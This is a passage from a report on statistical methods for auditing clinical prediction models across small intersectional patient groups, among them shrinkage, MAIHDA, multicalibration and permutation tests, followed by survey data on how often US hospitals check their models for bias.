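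| Patients with the outcome in each group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 points | 17 points | 27 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| 300 | 3 points | 5 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |

If a regulator allowed a gap of at most ten points and audited 20 groups of 30 people, it would reject this model almost every time.

Some real groups are even smaller. Lett and colleagues also tested their models on 22,222 visits to a children's hospital. American Indian or Alaska Native patients made 28 of those visits, 11 of which ended in admission. For the non-Hispanic boys among these patients, the false negative rate after correction for single attributes was 13%, with a 95% interval from zero to 32%.

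### Why gap measures run too high

Chance tends to make gaps between groups look too large, as Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) explain in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. If two groups have the same true sensitivity, noise will still push one group's measured result above the other's. The size of the gap is positive whichever group comes out ahead, so the errors do not cancel.

For the variance, a measure of how widely the groups' results spread, Lum and colleagues derive the exact bias:

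expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example of 20 groups with 30 cases each, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 7.3² = 53, so an auditor would expect the measured sensitivities to have a standard deviation of about 7 points even though the groups do not differ. If the true sensitivities had a standard deviation of 5 points, the auditor would expect the measured sensitivities to have one of about 9 points.

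The paper covers six measures, including the difference and the ratio between the best and worst groups. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups, every measure came out too high, and the error grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. This can mislead an auditor about where to look, since a model might seem more uneven across 40 combinations of race and age than across two sexes only because there are more groups with fewer patients in each.

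Adding a confidence interval does not necessarily help. A common way to calculate one is the bootstrap, in which a computer redraws patients at random from the data many times and recalculates the measure each time. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a model performed equally well in 100 groups of 50 people each. The 95% bootstrap interval for the variance in performance across groups never contained the true value. When the model's performance did differ between groups, the interval contained the true value 15% of the time. Each redraw adds noise to the noise already in the data, which pushes the whole interval upwards.

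Lum and colleagues worked out how much variance both sources of noise add, so that an auditor can subtract it. They tried the correction on a model that uses 1994 census records to predict which Americans earn more than $50,000. Before the correction, the model's sensitivity appeared to vary significantly by race and by age. Afterwards, the intervals for this variation included zero, so the original finding was unreliable. A real gap could still easily have gone unnoticed, since the smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data.

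### Calibration error in small groups

Calibration has the same problem. To get a single figure for calibration error, auditors usually sort patients into bins by predicted risk, take the difference between the average prediction and the observed rate in each bin, and average the absolute differences. A bin with few patients will show a difference even if every prediction is right.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model scores two groups, one of 15,000 patients and one of 150, and the auditor uses 15 bins, so that each bin holds 1,000 patients from the larger group or 10 from the smaller one. In bins where the true risk is about 20%, the observed rate will differ from it by about 1 percentage point on average in the larger group and about 10 in the smaller one. The auditor would conclude that the model is ten times worse calibrated for the smaller group.

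In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) confirmed this bias in simulations and found it was worst for well-calibrated models and small samples. They proposed a version of the measure that depends much less on sample size. AUC estimates do not have this bias, but they are just as uncertain in a small group.

One study audited two real models. The first predicted reoffending among young people in Catalonia from 4,652 records. Even after excluding every group with fewer than 100 people in the test data, 41 groups remained, and the results were so uncertain that they supported almost no reliable conclusions about fairness. The second predicted depression from national registry data, with about 160,000 people in the test set and at least 2,000 in every group. Its differences between groups were clear, with AUC ranging from 0.6 to 0.75 and calibration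 clearly better for some groups than others. Intersectional disparities can therefore be measured with enough data, but few hospitals have data on that scale.

The bias also matters when interpreting Lett and colleagues' results. With correction for single attributes, their model's calibration error was 0.119 for American Indian or Alaska Native men and 0.091 for Asian men. American Indian or Alaska Native patients of both sexes accounted for only 427 visits, so part of the men's higher error may come from the small sample. Comparing two versions of the model within the same group is safer, because the group's size does not change.

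### Testing many groups at once

An auditor can test each gap for statistical significance, but tests at the usual 5% level will flag about one in 20 of the groups that have no real disparity. If no group has a real disparity, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) with 20 independent tests and 96% with 64. Testing all 728 groups would produce about 36 false alarms on average.

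The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to find. With 290 cases per group, an auditor making one comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. Correcting for 20 comparisons lowers that chance to about 40%, and restoring it to 80% would take about 560 cases per group. The correction is also stricter than necessary when groups overlap, as most of the 728 do. Himmelreich and colleagues leave the problem of overlapping groups open.

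Kearns and colleagues, however, write in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that estimating results for so many groups is "not a large obstacle", because the data needed grows with the number of attributes, not the number of groups. By a standard bound, about 1,600 patients are enough to estimate 64 quantities at once to within 5 percentage points. Doubling the number of binary attributes from six to twelve increases the full combinations from 64 to 4,096, but raises the requirement only to about 2,400 patients.

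The bound is correct, but it applies to shares of *all* patients, such as the share who are Black women over 65 whose sepsis the model missed. If a group makes up 1% of patients, an error of 5 percentage points is five times the size of the group. The bound therefore gives useful results for large groups but almost none for the small groups that intersectional audits are mainly about.

### Which groups count

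An auditor cannot demand equal performance in every conceivable group because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. For example, a sepsis model with a sensitivity of 80% has a sensitivity of zero among the sepsis patients it missed. The auditor therefore has to define the groups by a rule that does not depend on the model's errors.

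Protected attributes provide such a rule, but with six two-valued attributes, each patient still belongs to 63 of the 728 groups, and the observed risk can differ between them. Suppose a model gives a Black woman a risk of 20%. Among patients with that score, 20% of women and 20% of Black patients have the outcome, but 30% of Black women do. The model is calibrated for women and for Black patients but understates the risk for Black women. Adding her age and disability might change the observed rate again, and with enough attributes she would be the only person in the group, so the rate could only be zero or 100%. Philosophers call this dependence on the choice of group the reference class problem, and *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) applies it to risk scores.

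In practice, sample size often determines which groups an audit can compare. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, describe their earlier audit of a model that helped a health system in the American Midwest decide which covid-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. They wanted to compare combinations of age and race, but had so few patients that they put everyone who was neither White nor Black into one category. This hid any difference between the Asian and American Indian patients in it, and they concluded that the results for the category were of little use. Lett and colleagues considered only groups that made up at least 0.1% of their patients, which at the adult hospital means about 160 visits.

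Such limits are understandable, but they tend to exclude the people an audit is supposed to protect. It would be better to choose groups based on reasons for concern, such as a history of worse care or a plausible way for the model to fail, and to list those too small to test alongside the results for the rest. Interviews with patients and clinicians, like those at Stanford, could help identify those reasons. Choosing the groups will still involve judgement, and people will disagree about it.

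### Whether a standard can bind where nobody can test it

La Cava and colleagues apply the principle that "ought implies can" to developers who cannot equalise every measure at once. A developer could similarly argue that nobody can have a duty to show that a model works for Black women over 65 with a disability if the data include only nine of them. Under this argument, the developer is excused from supplying proof, but the model is no safer for those nine women.

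One option is to relax the standard for small groups. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population and require the product to stay below a limit, which makes the rule testable. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this violates a condition they call minimal justice, which forbids a lower standard for some groups than for others. With a limit of 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass.

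The rule also gives developers a reason not to collect data. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate in a group that makes up 1% of the data. The gap (0.7) times the group's share of the data (0.01) is 0.007, which passes. If the developer collects more records from the group and its share rises to 2%, the product becomes 0.014 and the same model fails. Himmelreich and colleagues measured this product on four public datasets while adding more people from small groups, and it usually rose.

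Like Mittelstadt and his co-authors, they prefer a minimum standard for every group, and they describe two ways to test it. An "optimist" presumes that the model meets the minimum until the data show otherwise. A "pessimist" presumes that it does not. Both use the same interval for a group with observed performance *m* and *n* patients:

*m* ± 1.64 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

The optimist fails the model if the top of the interval is below the minimum, and the pessimist fails it unless the bottom is above. With a minimum sensitivity of 70%, the results are:

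| Cases caught | Observed sensitivity | Interval | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% | Pass | Fail |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 68% to 92% | Pass | Fail |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 76% to 84% | Pass | Pass |
| 192 of 300 | 64% | 59% to 69% | Fail | Fail |

The two tests agree about large groups, but for small ones the result depends on the test's presumption. The optimist's test passes a model that missed half the cases in a group of ten. It may also reward a developer for not collecting data, as Himmelreich and colleagues admit, because more data can only expose a bad model. They found little sign of this on 18 public datasets, where the optimist's score tended to rise as they added data. But they retrained the model each time, so the extra data could improve it, whereas an auditor who gathers more records about a finished model leaves the model unchanged.

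The pessimist's test gives developers a reason to collect data, but few models could pass it. If a model's true sensitivity is 80% and a group has 30 cases, the model has about a 43% chance of passing for that group and practically no chance of passing for all 20 such groups. Rejecting the model would not help patients in these groups if clinicians do worse without it.

Both tests are also unreliable in very small groups. For the girls in the Toronto ultrasound trial, the model caught all six obstructed kidneys, so *m* = 1 and the formula gives an interval of zero width. Even the pessimist's test would pass the model at any minimum below 100%, although six cases are too few to rule out a much lower sensitivity. Himmelreich and colleagues offer their tests as illustrations, and an auditor would need a better interval.

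Their distinction is still useful because it separates the standard from the evidence that a model meets it. A regulator can set the same minimum for every group and decide separately what to do when the data don't show whether a model meets it. The pessimist's presumption is reasonable for large groups, where a developer who lacks evidence could have collected it. For very small groups, a regulator could allow the model on condition that the developer reports the group as untested and keeps adding cases from other hospitals and later years.

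## Statistical methods for auditing many small groups

Collecting more cases from a small group can take years, so statisticians have developed methods to learn more from the records an auditor already has. Most of these methods add information from outside the group, such as other groups' results. This makes the estimates steadier, but each one depends on an assumption about how similar the groups are.

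An auditor who doesn't want to make that assumption can keep every group separate and report a confidence interval for each. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), which audits predictions of death in hospital, does this for combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance with at least five deaths. It uses the Wilson interval, which doesn't shrink to zero width when a model catches every case. For the six girls in the Toronto ultrasound trial, the Wilson interval for sensitivity runs from 61% to 100%, which is correct but too wide to support firm conclusions. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in extremely small groups and uses Bayesian models for those groups instead.

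### Shrinkage

Shrinkage means pulling a small group's noisy estimate towards what is known of other groups. The auditor needs the number of cases in each group, the number the model caught, and a prior, which is a distribution describing how sensitivity varies between groups. A Beta distribution is convenient because Beta(40,10) works like 50 earlier cases of which the model caught 40. Suppose this prior describes the other groups well, and the model catches 5 of 10 cases in a new group:

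shrunken sensitivity = (5 + 40)/(10 + 50) = 75%

The group's raw figure was 50%, which is 30 points below the average of 80%. The group's own 10 cases are a sixth of the 60 in the calculation, so the adjusted estimate is only a sixth as far from the average, 5 points below it at 75%. The 95% interval narrows from 24–76% to about 63–85%.

Shrinkage works well against noise. In the earlier example of 20 groups with 30 cases each, chance alone made the best and worst groups appear to differ by 27 points. Shrinking the estimates with the same prior reduces that false gap to about 10 points.

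It can also hide a real failure. If the model really does catch only half the cases in the new group, the shrunken estimate takes a long time to reveal it:

| Cases | Caught | Raw sensitivity | Shrunken sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 75% |
| 50 | 25 | 50% | 65% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 60% |
| 500 | 250 | 50% | 53% |

With a minimum standard of 70%, the group would pass until it had more than 25 cases. Shrinkage reduces the average error across many groups, but it increases the error for groups unlike the others, which are the ones an audit is meant to find.

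An auditor can limit the damage by publishing the raw counts and the probability that sensitivity is below the minimum. Under the Beta(40,10) prior, that probability is about 5% before the auditor sees the new group's data and 18% afterwards. That increase is a good reason to collect more cases, even though the estimated sensitivity of 75% looks acceptable.

A developer could also cheat by choosing a favourable prior. With Beta(400,100), which has the same average, the estimate for the new group would be 79%. A regulator should therefore fix the prior in advance or require *empirical Bayes*, which uses the spread of the groups' own results to set how strongly to shrink. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) uses empirical Bayes as a secondary method for small groups in clinical AI. Shrinkage would be familiar to drug regulators,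 since guidance on clinical trials already proposes it for comparing treatment effects between groups, according to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026).

### Choosing what to shrink towards

The overall average is a poor target for shrinking small-group estimates when disadvantages add up. Suppose sensitivity is 80% in White men and 70% in both White women and Black men. If the two deficits add, sensitivity will be 60% in Black women, and pulling their estimate towards the overall average would bias it upwards.

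A multilevel model can use the 60% as its target. Epidemiologists developed a version called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy) to study health inequalities. *Intersectional inequalities in COVID-19 morbidity and mortality in Sweden* is a typical example. An auditor could apply MAIHDA to a prediction model by keeping only the patients who had the outcome and analysing whether the prediction model flagged each of them.

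Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, explain the steps. The analyst assigns each person to a stratum, which is one full combination of attributes, and fits two models:

- **Model 1:** result = overall average + stratum's deviation + individual's deviation
- **Model 2:** result = overall average + separate effects of sex, race, age and so on + stratum's remaining deviation + individual's deviation

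Model 1 shrinks each stratum towards the overall average, and Model 2 shrinks it towards what the separate attributes predict. In Model 1, the weight on a stratum's own data is its reliability:

reliability = between-stratum variance / (between-stratum variance + within-stratum variance/n)

Here n is the number of people in the stratum. The tutorial's simulated dataset has 33,000 people in 384 strata, and the outcome is HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. The raw stratum averages ranged from 23.5 to 53.8 mmol/mol. Shrinkage narrowed the range to 34.2–48.1 mmol/mol, because many of the extreme values came from strata with few people.

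If adding the separate attributes to the model removes nearly all the variance between strata, the differences are additive, so the problem in Black women, for example, is the sum of the problems in women and in Black patients. If much of the variance remains, some of the differences are specific to combinations of attributes.

Model 2 can mislead in the very case that intersectional audits are meant to detect. In the first example of a hidden failure, sensitivity was 60% in Black women and White men and 90% in the other two groups. Sex and race separately explain none of this variation, so Model 2 predicts 75% for every group and pulls the estimate for Black women up towards that figure. The pull might be mild with 100 cases per group but could be strong with 10.

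Evans and colleagues advise checking whether the smallest strata all belong to one minority, because the model would then shrink that minority's estimates the most. They cite simulations in which MAIHDA was accurate with an average of about 10 people per stratum, but nobody has established how widely this holds. In an audit of sensitivity, only people who had the outcome would count toward that average.

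### Structured regression

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, let the data decide how much to shrink and towards what. Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate the raw measure, such as the false negative rate, in every group.
2. Describe each group by its attributes, by an indicator for the exact combination, and by clinical averages such as the number of earlier hospital stays.
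3. Fit a lasso regression, which penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Larger groups get more weight.
4. Choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting the regression on part of the data and checking it on the rest.

With no penalty, the method returns the raw estimates. With a very strong one, it gives every group the same estimate.

The researchers tested this on a readmission model for patients with diabetes. They treated the model's performance on 73,988 admissions to American hospitals as the truth, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, and checked how close each method's estimates came to it. Dividing patients by race, age and gender gave 32 groups. Eight of these had fewer than 10 patients in a sample, and there were six Hispanic women over 80.

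Structured regression and two simpler shrinkage methods, one of them empirical Bayes, were much more accurate than the raw estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The three performed similarly. The main advantage of structured regression was its trustworthy confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. Shrinkage therefore improves estimates for small groups but reduces the uncertainty about them only modestly.

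The method can also test whether attributes explain the differences between groups. In the readmission model, false positive rates varied by group even after adjusting for the clinical averages. The test detected no variation in false negative rates, but the intervals were so wide that Herlihy and colleagues attribute this to the sample size rather than concluding that the groups were equal. They also point out that a benign explanation for a gap would not reduce the harm it causes.

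In their second experiment, the researchers compared the errors of speech recognition software on 4,282 audio clips from 105 people. When they treated the clips as independent, they found strong evidence of an effect specific to combinations of race and gender. When they first averaged the errors for each speaker, the evidence disappeared. Epic's sepsis model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a hospital auditor who treated those scores as independent could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

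### Borrowing from patients without scores

A hospital often has far more patients than the model has scored. Wastvedt and colleagues found a way to use the others in auditing the covid-19 transfer model described earlier. Because a transfer might prevent the bad outcome, they define a case as a patient who would have been readmitted or died within 30 days *without* a transfer. They then rewrite the group's false negative rate as follows:

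group's rate = overall rate × (group's share of missed cases / group's share of all cases)

If a model misses 20% of cases overall, and a group makes up 2% of all cases but 3% of the missed cases, the group's false negative rate is 30%.

The formula is exact, and the gain comes from how the researchers estimate the group's share of all cases. Their older method used only untreated members of the group who had the outcome, possibly only a handful of people. The new one uses every scored patient, multiplying each patient's estimated risk by the probability that someone with that patient's characteristics belongs to the group. Estimating that probability requires neither a score nor an outcome, so the auditor can also use other patients' records. An algorithm gives those records a weight from 0 to 1, choosing the weight that yields the best predictions of group membership among the scored patients.

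In exchange, the auditor must make the strong assumption that a patient's group doesn't help predict risk once the recorded characteristics are known. This would fail for colorectal cancer in the study of family history described earlier, where the same recorded answer meant different risks for Black and White participants. The researchers report simulations in which the estimates remained reasonably accurate when the assumption was false.

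The data covered 3,649 patients with covid-19 and 8,449 others from the same health system. The new method let the researchers split their earlier category for patients who were neither White nor Black, although they still had to group 14 Pacific Islanders with Asian patients. The estimate for Black patients became much more precise, even though the model had missed only 11 cases among them.

For the approximately 55 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the older method gave a false negative rate of 100% with no interval. The new method gave a more believable estimate, but its interval ran from 0% to 100% and so excluded no possible rate. The outside records barely contributed to these results because the algorithm gave them a weight of 0.004. The improvement came almost entirely from better use of the scored patients' data.

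### Searching for groups nobody named

Every method so far starts from a list of groups. The next methods search for a group on which the model fails, and that group might be one nobody would have thought to list.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which is calibration within every one of a large, possibly overlapping, collection of groups. The collection could contain every combination of up to four recorded characteristics, for instance, as long as each group is reasonably large. For every group and every predicted risk *v*, the definition requires:

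|*v* − true average risk of the group's members with prediction *v*| ≤ α

The tolerance α might be 5 percentage points. To meet it, a computer searches the groups and predicted risks for a set of patients whose observed risk differs from the prediction by more than α. It corrects their predictions and searches again.

The computer has to start again after each correction because the correction affects other groups. In the earlier example, a model predicted a 20% risk for a group of women. Overall, 20% of them had the outcome, but among the Black women 30% did, so the computer raises the Black women's prediction to 30%. If they made up a fifth of the group, only 17.5% of the remaining women had the outcome, so the remaining women's prediction also needs correcting if the tolerance is tight enough. The process always ends, because every correction brings the predictions closer to the true risks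 overall. For the same reason, multicalibration reduces accuracy by almost nothing, unlike training for equal error rates.

An auditor needs only the search, and can report the first failing set without correcting it. Kearns and colleagues search in a similar way for groups with unequal error rates. Checking every group takes too long when the collection is very large, and both teams prove that no faster method works in general. In practice an auditor has to use a machine-learning model to look for likely failures, and the model may miss some.

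The guarantees also require a great deal of data. The number of patients the theorem calls for grows with log(number of groups)/(α^5.5 × γ^1.5), where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. For 728 groups, a tolerance of 10 points and groups of at least 10%, this comes to 66 million patients if the theorem's unstated constant is 1. That number is sufficient, and real problems may need far fewer patients, but no hospital could rely on the guarantee. Multicalibration also does not help with biased labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address only discrimination that arises while a model learns from data, not discrimination already in the data.

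### Why a search needs held-out data

A search through enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance. In the example of 20 groups with 30 cases each, the worst group appeared to have a sensitivity of about 66%, although its true sensitivity was 80%. An auditor who tested that group on the same 30 cases would get the same misleading result. On 30 new cases, its expected sensitivity would be 80%, whereas a real failure would persist.

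The usual solution is to search for high-error groups in one part of the data and test them in another. An auditor might fit a decision tree to the model's errors in the first part, which splits patients by characteristics such as age and diagnosis until it isolates a group with a high error rate. The auditor then measures that group's error rate in the second part, which played no role in choosing the group. Splitting the data in half increases standard errors by about 40%, so small failures become harder to confirm.

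This problem is worse in the multicalibration loop because each correction determines which sets of patients the algorithm checks next. Using fresh data for every pass would require a very large sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead answer each query to the data with a technique from privacy research that stops the loop from adapting too closely to individual patients.

### Testing whether any group fails

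With limited data it may be easier to find out *whether* a model fails some group than to identify the group. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, designed a test for this. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. The test looks for any group whose true risk differs from the predicted risk by more than a tolerance chosen in advance:

1. Split the audit data into two parts.
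2. On the first part, train several models to predict the *residual*, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted risk. A patient who died after a prediction of 10% has a residual of 0.9.
3. Sort the patients in the second part by predicted residual, largest first.
4. Go down the list adding up the actual residuals, weighted by the predicted ones and adjusted for the tolerance, and record the highest total.
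5. Compare this peak with the peaks from simulated outcomes in which the model is only just within tolerance.

If the model doesn't underestimate any group's risk, the total should stay near zero or fall. If it does underestimate a group's risk, that group's members will tend to be near the top of the list, and the total will rise until it has passed them. The position of the peak therefore indicates the group's size. To learn which characteristics define the group, the auditor shuffles one variable at a time and measures how much the peak drops.

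The researchers tried this on a model that predicts death within one year, trained on 250,000 patients at San Francisco's public hospital. With audit samples of 4,000 to 8,000 and a tolerance of 2.5 points, the test detected far more often than older tests did that the model underestimated some patients' risk. These patients were under 60 and had a predicted risk above 40%. A list of protected attributes would not have included this group, because it is defined partly by the model's prediction. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) has since applied the test to models that detect skin cancer.

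Passing the test is weak evidence of fairness. Feng and colleagues compare the test to presuming innocence, because a model passes whenever there are too few data to show that it fails. The test also cannot find a group defined by something the auditor left out of the data. The result also depends on the tolerance. Van Calster and colleagues note that calibration for every possible combination of characteristics is practically unachievable, so every real model would fail with a tolerance of zero and enough patients.

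### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test checks whether chance could explain a gap between groups. It randomly reassigns patients' group labels many times and recalculates the gap each time, which shows how large the gaps would be if group membership made no difference.

*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) presents a free toolkit based on this idea. The toolkit first reports gaps by race, by gender and by the two combined. It then estimates each group's error rates with a model that predicts the outcome from patients' other characteristics, and compares the differences between groups with those that appear when the labels are shuffled. The resulting "u-value" is near zero when the two sets of differences are similar.

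The toolkit's first test was a model that predicts which patients will need surgery within six months of a glaucoma diagnosis. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases*, then applied it to models of bleeding in people taking antidepressants and of stroke within two years in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. All three used data from All of Us, an American research programme that makes a point of recruiting underrepresented groups. These are the largest gaps for glaucoma and stroke, in percentage points:

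| Model and measure | By race | By gender | By race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma surgery: share flagged | 10 | 7 | 20 |
| Glaucoma surgery: sensitivity | 8 | 17 | 33 |
| Glaucoma surgery: false positive rate | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| Stroke: share flagged | 13 | 2 | 14 |
| Stroke: sensitivity | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Stroke: false positive rate | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The four groups in each case were Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The bleeding study also had 183 Asian patients among its 12,850 participants. At the average bleeding rate of 5.2%, only about 10 of them would have had a bleed, including about two of the 43 who took citalopram. Gaps in the share flagged and the false positive rate were small in this study, but gaps in sensitivity were larger and generally grew when the researchers combined race with gender.

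Dividing patients into more and smaller groups makes gaps look larger even in a fair model, and the stroke result may be an example. Suppose true sensitivity was 70% in all four groups and they shared the 353 strokes in the test data equally. Chance alone would then produce a gap of about 10 points, or about 6 with all 977 strokes in the study. A gap of 9 is therefore poor evidence that the model treats any combination worse.

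The u-values for stroke were close to zero. For bleeding, they were zero for false alarms but averaged 0.14 to 0.32 for missed bleeds, above the researchers' limit of 0.10. Souligne and Subbian still conclude that most gaps resembled those under random group membership, partly because the groups' confidence intervals overlapped. This conclusion is too reassuring about missed bleeds, because two groups' 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

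The u-values were again near zero for the glaucoma model, and this result is the hardest to accept. Among patients who had surgery, the model identified 78% of White women and 45% of White men. If about 19% of each group had surgery, as in the whole study, a simple calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 52 points for the difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for this being the largest of six possible comparisons.

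Both results can be right because they concern different questions. The u-value adjusts for patients' other characteristics, so it can be near zero when differences in, say, other illnesses account for the gap. That suggests where a developer should look for the cause, but it doesn't rule out proxy discrimination or help the White men whose need for surgery the model missed.

Souligne and Subbian warn that u-values approach zero when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, whether or not the model is fair. In small groups, shuffled labels also produce large gaps, so a serious failure can look like chance. Auditors should always report the gaps alongside any u-value, and regulators should not accept a u-value as proof of fairness.

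### Where the steps of an audit break

An audit's accuracy cannot be checked on real records because the true size and cause of any disparity are unknown. *KAISEN* therefore used synthetic patients for 16 disease tasks, built in disparities of known size and cause, and checked what each step of its audit found. It does not claim clinical validity, and its results do not measure how unfair real models are, but they do show ways an audit can fail.

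The most common problem was a group too small to test. *KAISEN* calculates the smallest gap that an audit could reliably detect from n, the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest group:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/n)

The formula assumes a rate of 30% and gives a gap of 18 percentage points for 100 patients with the outcome and 60 points for 9. When groups were defined by both income and race, the smallest averaged less than one patient with the outcome, and the formula gave 298 points, although no gap can exceed 100.

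The groups with the largest gaps often had the least evidence. Groups defined by both race and insurance differed by 70 points on average, more than groups defined by any single attribute, but the researchers had not planned significance tests for these combinations and so could not claim that the gap was real. Age groups differed by 11 points, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of the 16 tasks. The models could still be biased by age, because the audit could only have detected a gap of at least 33 points.

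The step that looks for the cause of a gap classified all 144 standard test cases correctly when the researchers specified which features were proxies for group membership. With the wrong features, it failed without warning, as in the smaller test described earlier. In 48 runs with a faulty model, it found no material disparity in 36 and attributed the gap to bad labels in the other 12. When a faulty model and bad labels were both present, it could report only one cause, which was the model 21 times and the labels 27 times.

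In a real audit, the clean results from those 36 runs would look the same as clean results from a fair model. *KAISEN* recommends reporting the smallest detectable gap next to every gap and the list of chosen features next to every diagnosis. Both steps take little effort, and a regulator could require them now. The study also tests ways of reducing gaps and a monitor for use after deployment, which a later section covers.

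### Which method to use

| Question | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What can this group's own data establish? | Raw counts with a Wilson interval | The interval may be too wide to use |
| What is the best guess for a small group? | Shrinkage or structured regression | Hides a group that is unlike the others |
| Do disadvantages add up, or is a combination special? | MAIHDA, or structured regression's tests | Pulls an unusual combination towards what its separate attributes predict |
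| Can patients without scores or outcomes help? | Wastvedt and colleagues' estimators | Assumes group adds nothing to the recorded characteristics |
| Is the model miscalibrated for anyone? | Feng and colleagues' test | A pass may mean only that there were too few patients |
| Which group is it failing? | Multicalibration search or a decision tree, confirmed on held-out data | Finds chance failures if the auditor reuses the data |
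| Could chance explain the gap? | Permutation test | Misses real gaps in small groups |
| Do other characteristics account for the gap? | FairLogue's u-values | A value near zero can be mistaken for fairness |
| How large a gap could the audit have missed? | Smallest detectable gap, as in *KAISEN* | Depends on an assumed error rate |

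## What hospitals audit today and what audits have found

Hospitals do not have to use any of these methods, and many do much less. In its yearly survey of hospital technology, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks hospitals what share of their predictive models they have checked for bias. Each chief executive passes the survey to whoever knows most about the hospital's computer systems. Analysts weight the answers to reflect American hospitals as a whole in size, ownership, location and similar features.

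| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that replied (response rate) | 2,547 (58%) | 2,253 (51%) |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Checked some or a few | 29% | 17% |
| Checked at least a few | 73% | 74% |

The last three rows are percentages of the hospitals that use predictive models.

### Why people quote 44%

The 44% figure, from a study that Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues published in *Health Affairs*, is the share of hospitals that had checked all or most of their models for bias. Tradeoffs' interview with Nong, *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025), and the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* both describe it as the share that test for bias. Under that description, a hospital that had checked three of its ten models would be counted as not testing.

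*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* also counts only hospitals that check most or all of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* does the same and reports 45% for 2023 and 56.9% for 2024. This strict count is the better guide to whether anyone has checked a particular model, while the looser count of 73% is better for judging how many hospitals are able to check one at all.

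Between the two years, the strict count rose by 13 points and the looser one by 1 point. Hospitals that already checked some models seem to have begun checking more, while few other hospitals seem to have started. In 2024, 21% of hospitals answered "don't know" and about 5% said they had checked none. The "don't know" answers are a bad sign because the person filling in the form is supposed to know.

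### What a "yes" means

The survey explains bias only with an example, "false positive parity across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors". It has no questions about which groups the hospital compared, how many patients they contained, what the hospital found or what it did next. A hospital that once compared false alarms in 200 men and women can therefore give the same answer as one that spent months on an audit.

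In 2024, 62% of hospitals belonging to a health system had checked all or most models for bias, up from 46% the year before. Among independent hospitals, the share rose from 30% to 31%. The check must use data from the hospital "or health system", so one audit at a large teaching hospital may count for every small hospital in the same group, which could explain some of the gap.

Among for-profit hospitals, 85% reported checking their models for bias in 2023 and 83% in 2024, far more than among any other type of hospital. The percentages for checking accuracy were the same. A few large chains may have answered for all their hospitals. About half of American hospitals did not reply, and weighting by size and ownership cannot correct for the possibility that hospitals with something to report were more likely to reply.

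Small, mostly remote "critical access" hospitals also lag, with 47% having checked all or most of their models, compared with 60% of other hospitals. Among hospitals using the leading health-record vendor, 64% had done so, compared with 45% of those using other vendors. Independent hospitals are much less likely to use predictive models (37% did in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems). Nong points out that they face a poor choice between using tools they cannot check and missing any benefit the tools might bring.

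In interviews at 13 academic medical centres, some described a committee that reviewed every tool, while others left the decision to one person. Only four described any consideration of equity, even though all 13 are among the best-resourced hospitals in the country.

Nong doesn't think her survey results point to major clinical danger, because hospitals have lawyers and quality staff who watch over clinical care. She worries more about models for scheduling and billing. For example, a clinic may double-book a patient who is predicted to miss the appointment, leaving the patient five minutes with the doctor. Her concern about scheduling is reasonable, but the cost-predicting algorithm is a reason to worry more about clinical models than she does. It ran in a hospital with plenty of lawyers and quality staff, but outside researchers found the fault.

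There is no newer figure for bias checks. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed the 2025 survey, to which 2,351 hospitals (55%) replied. They found that 69% used predictive AI, but they reported only on adoption.

### Published models and cleared devices

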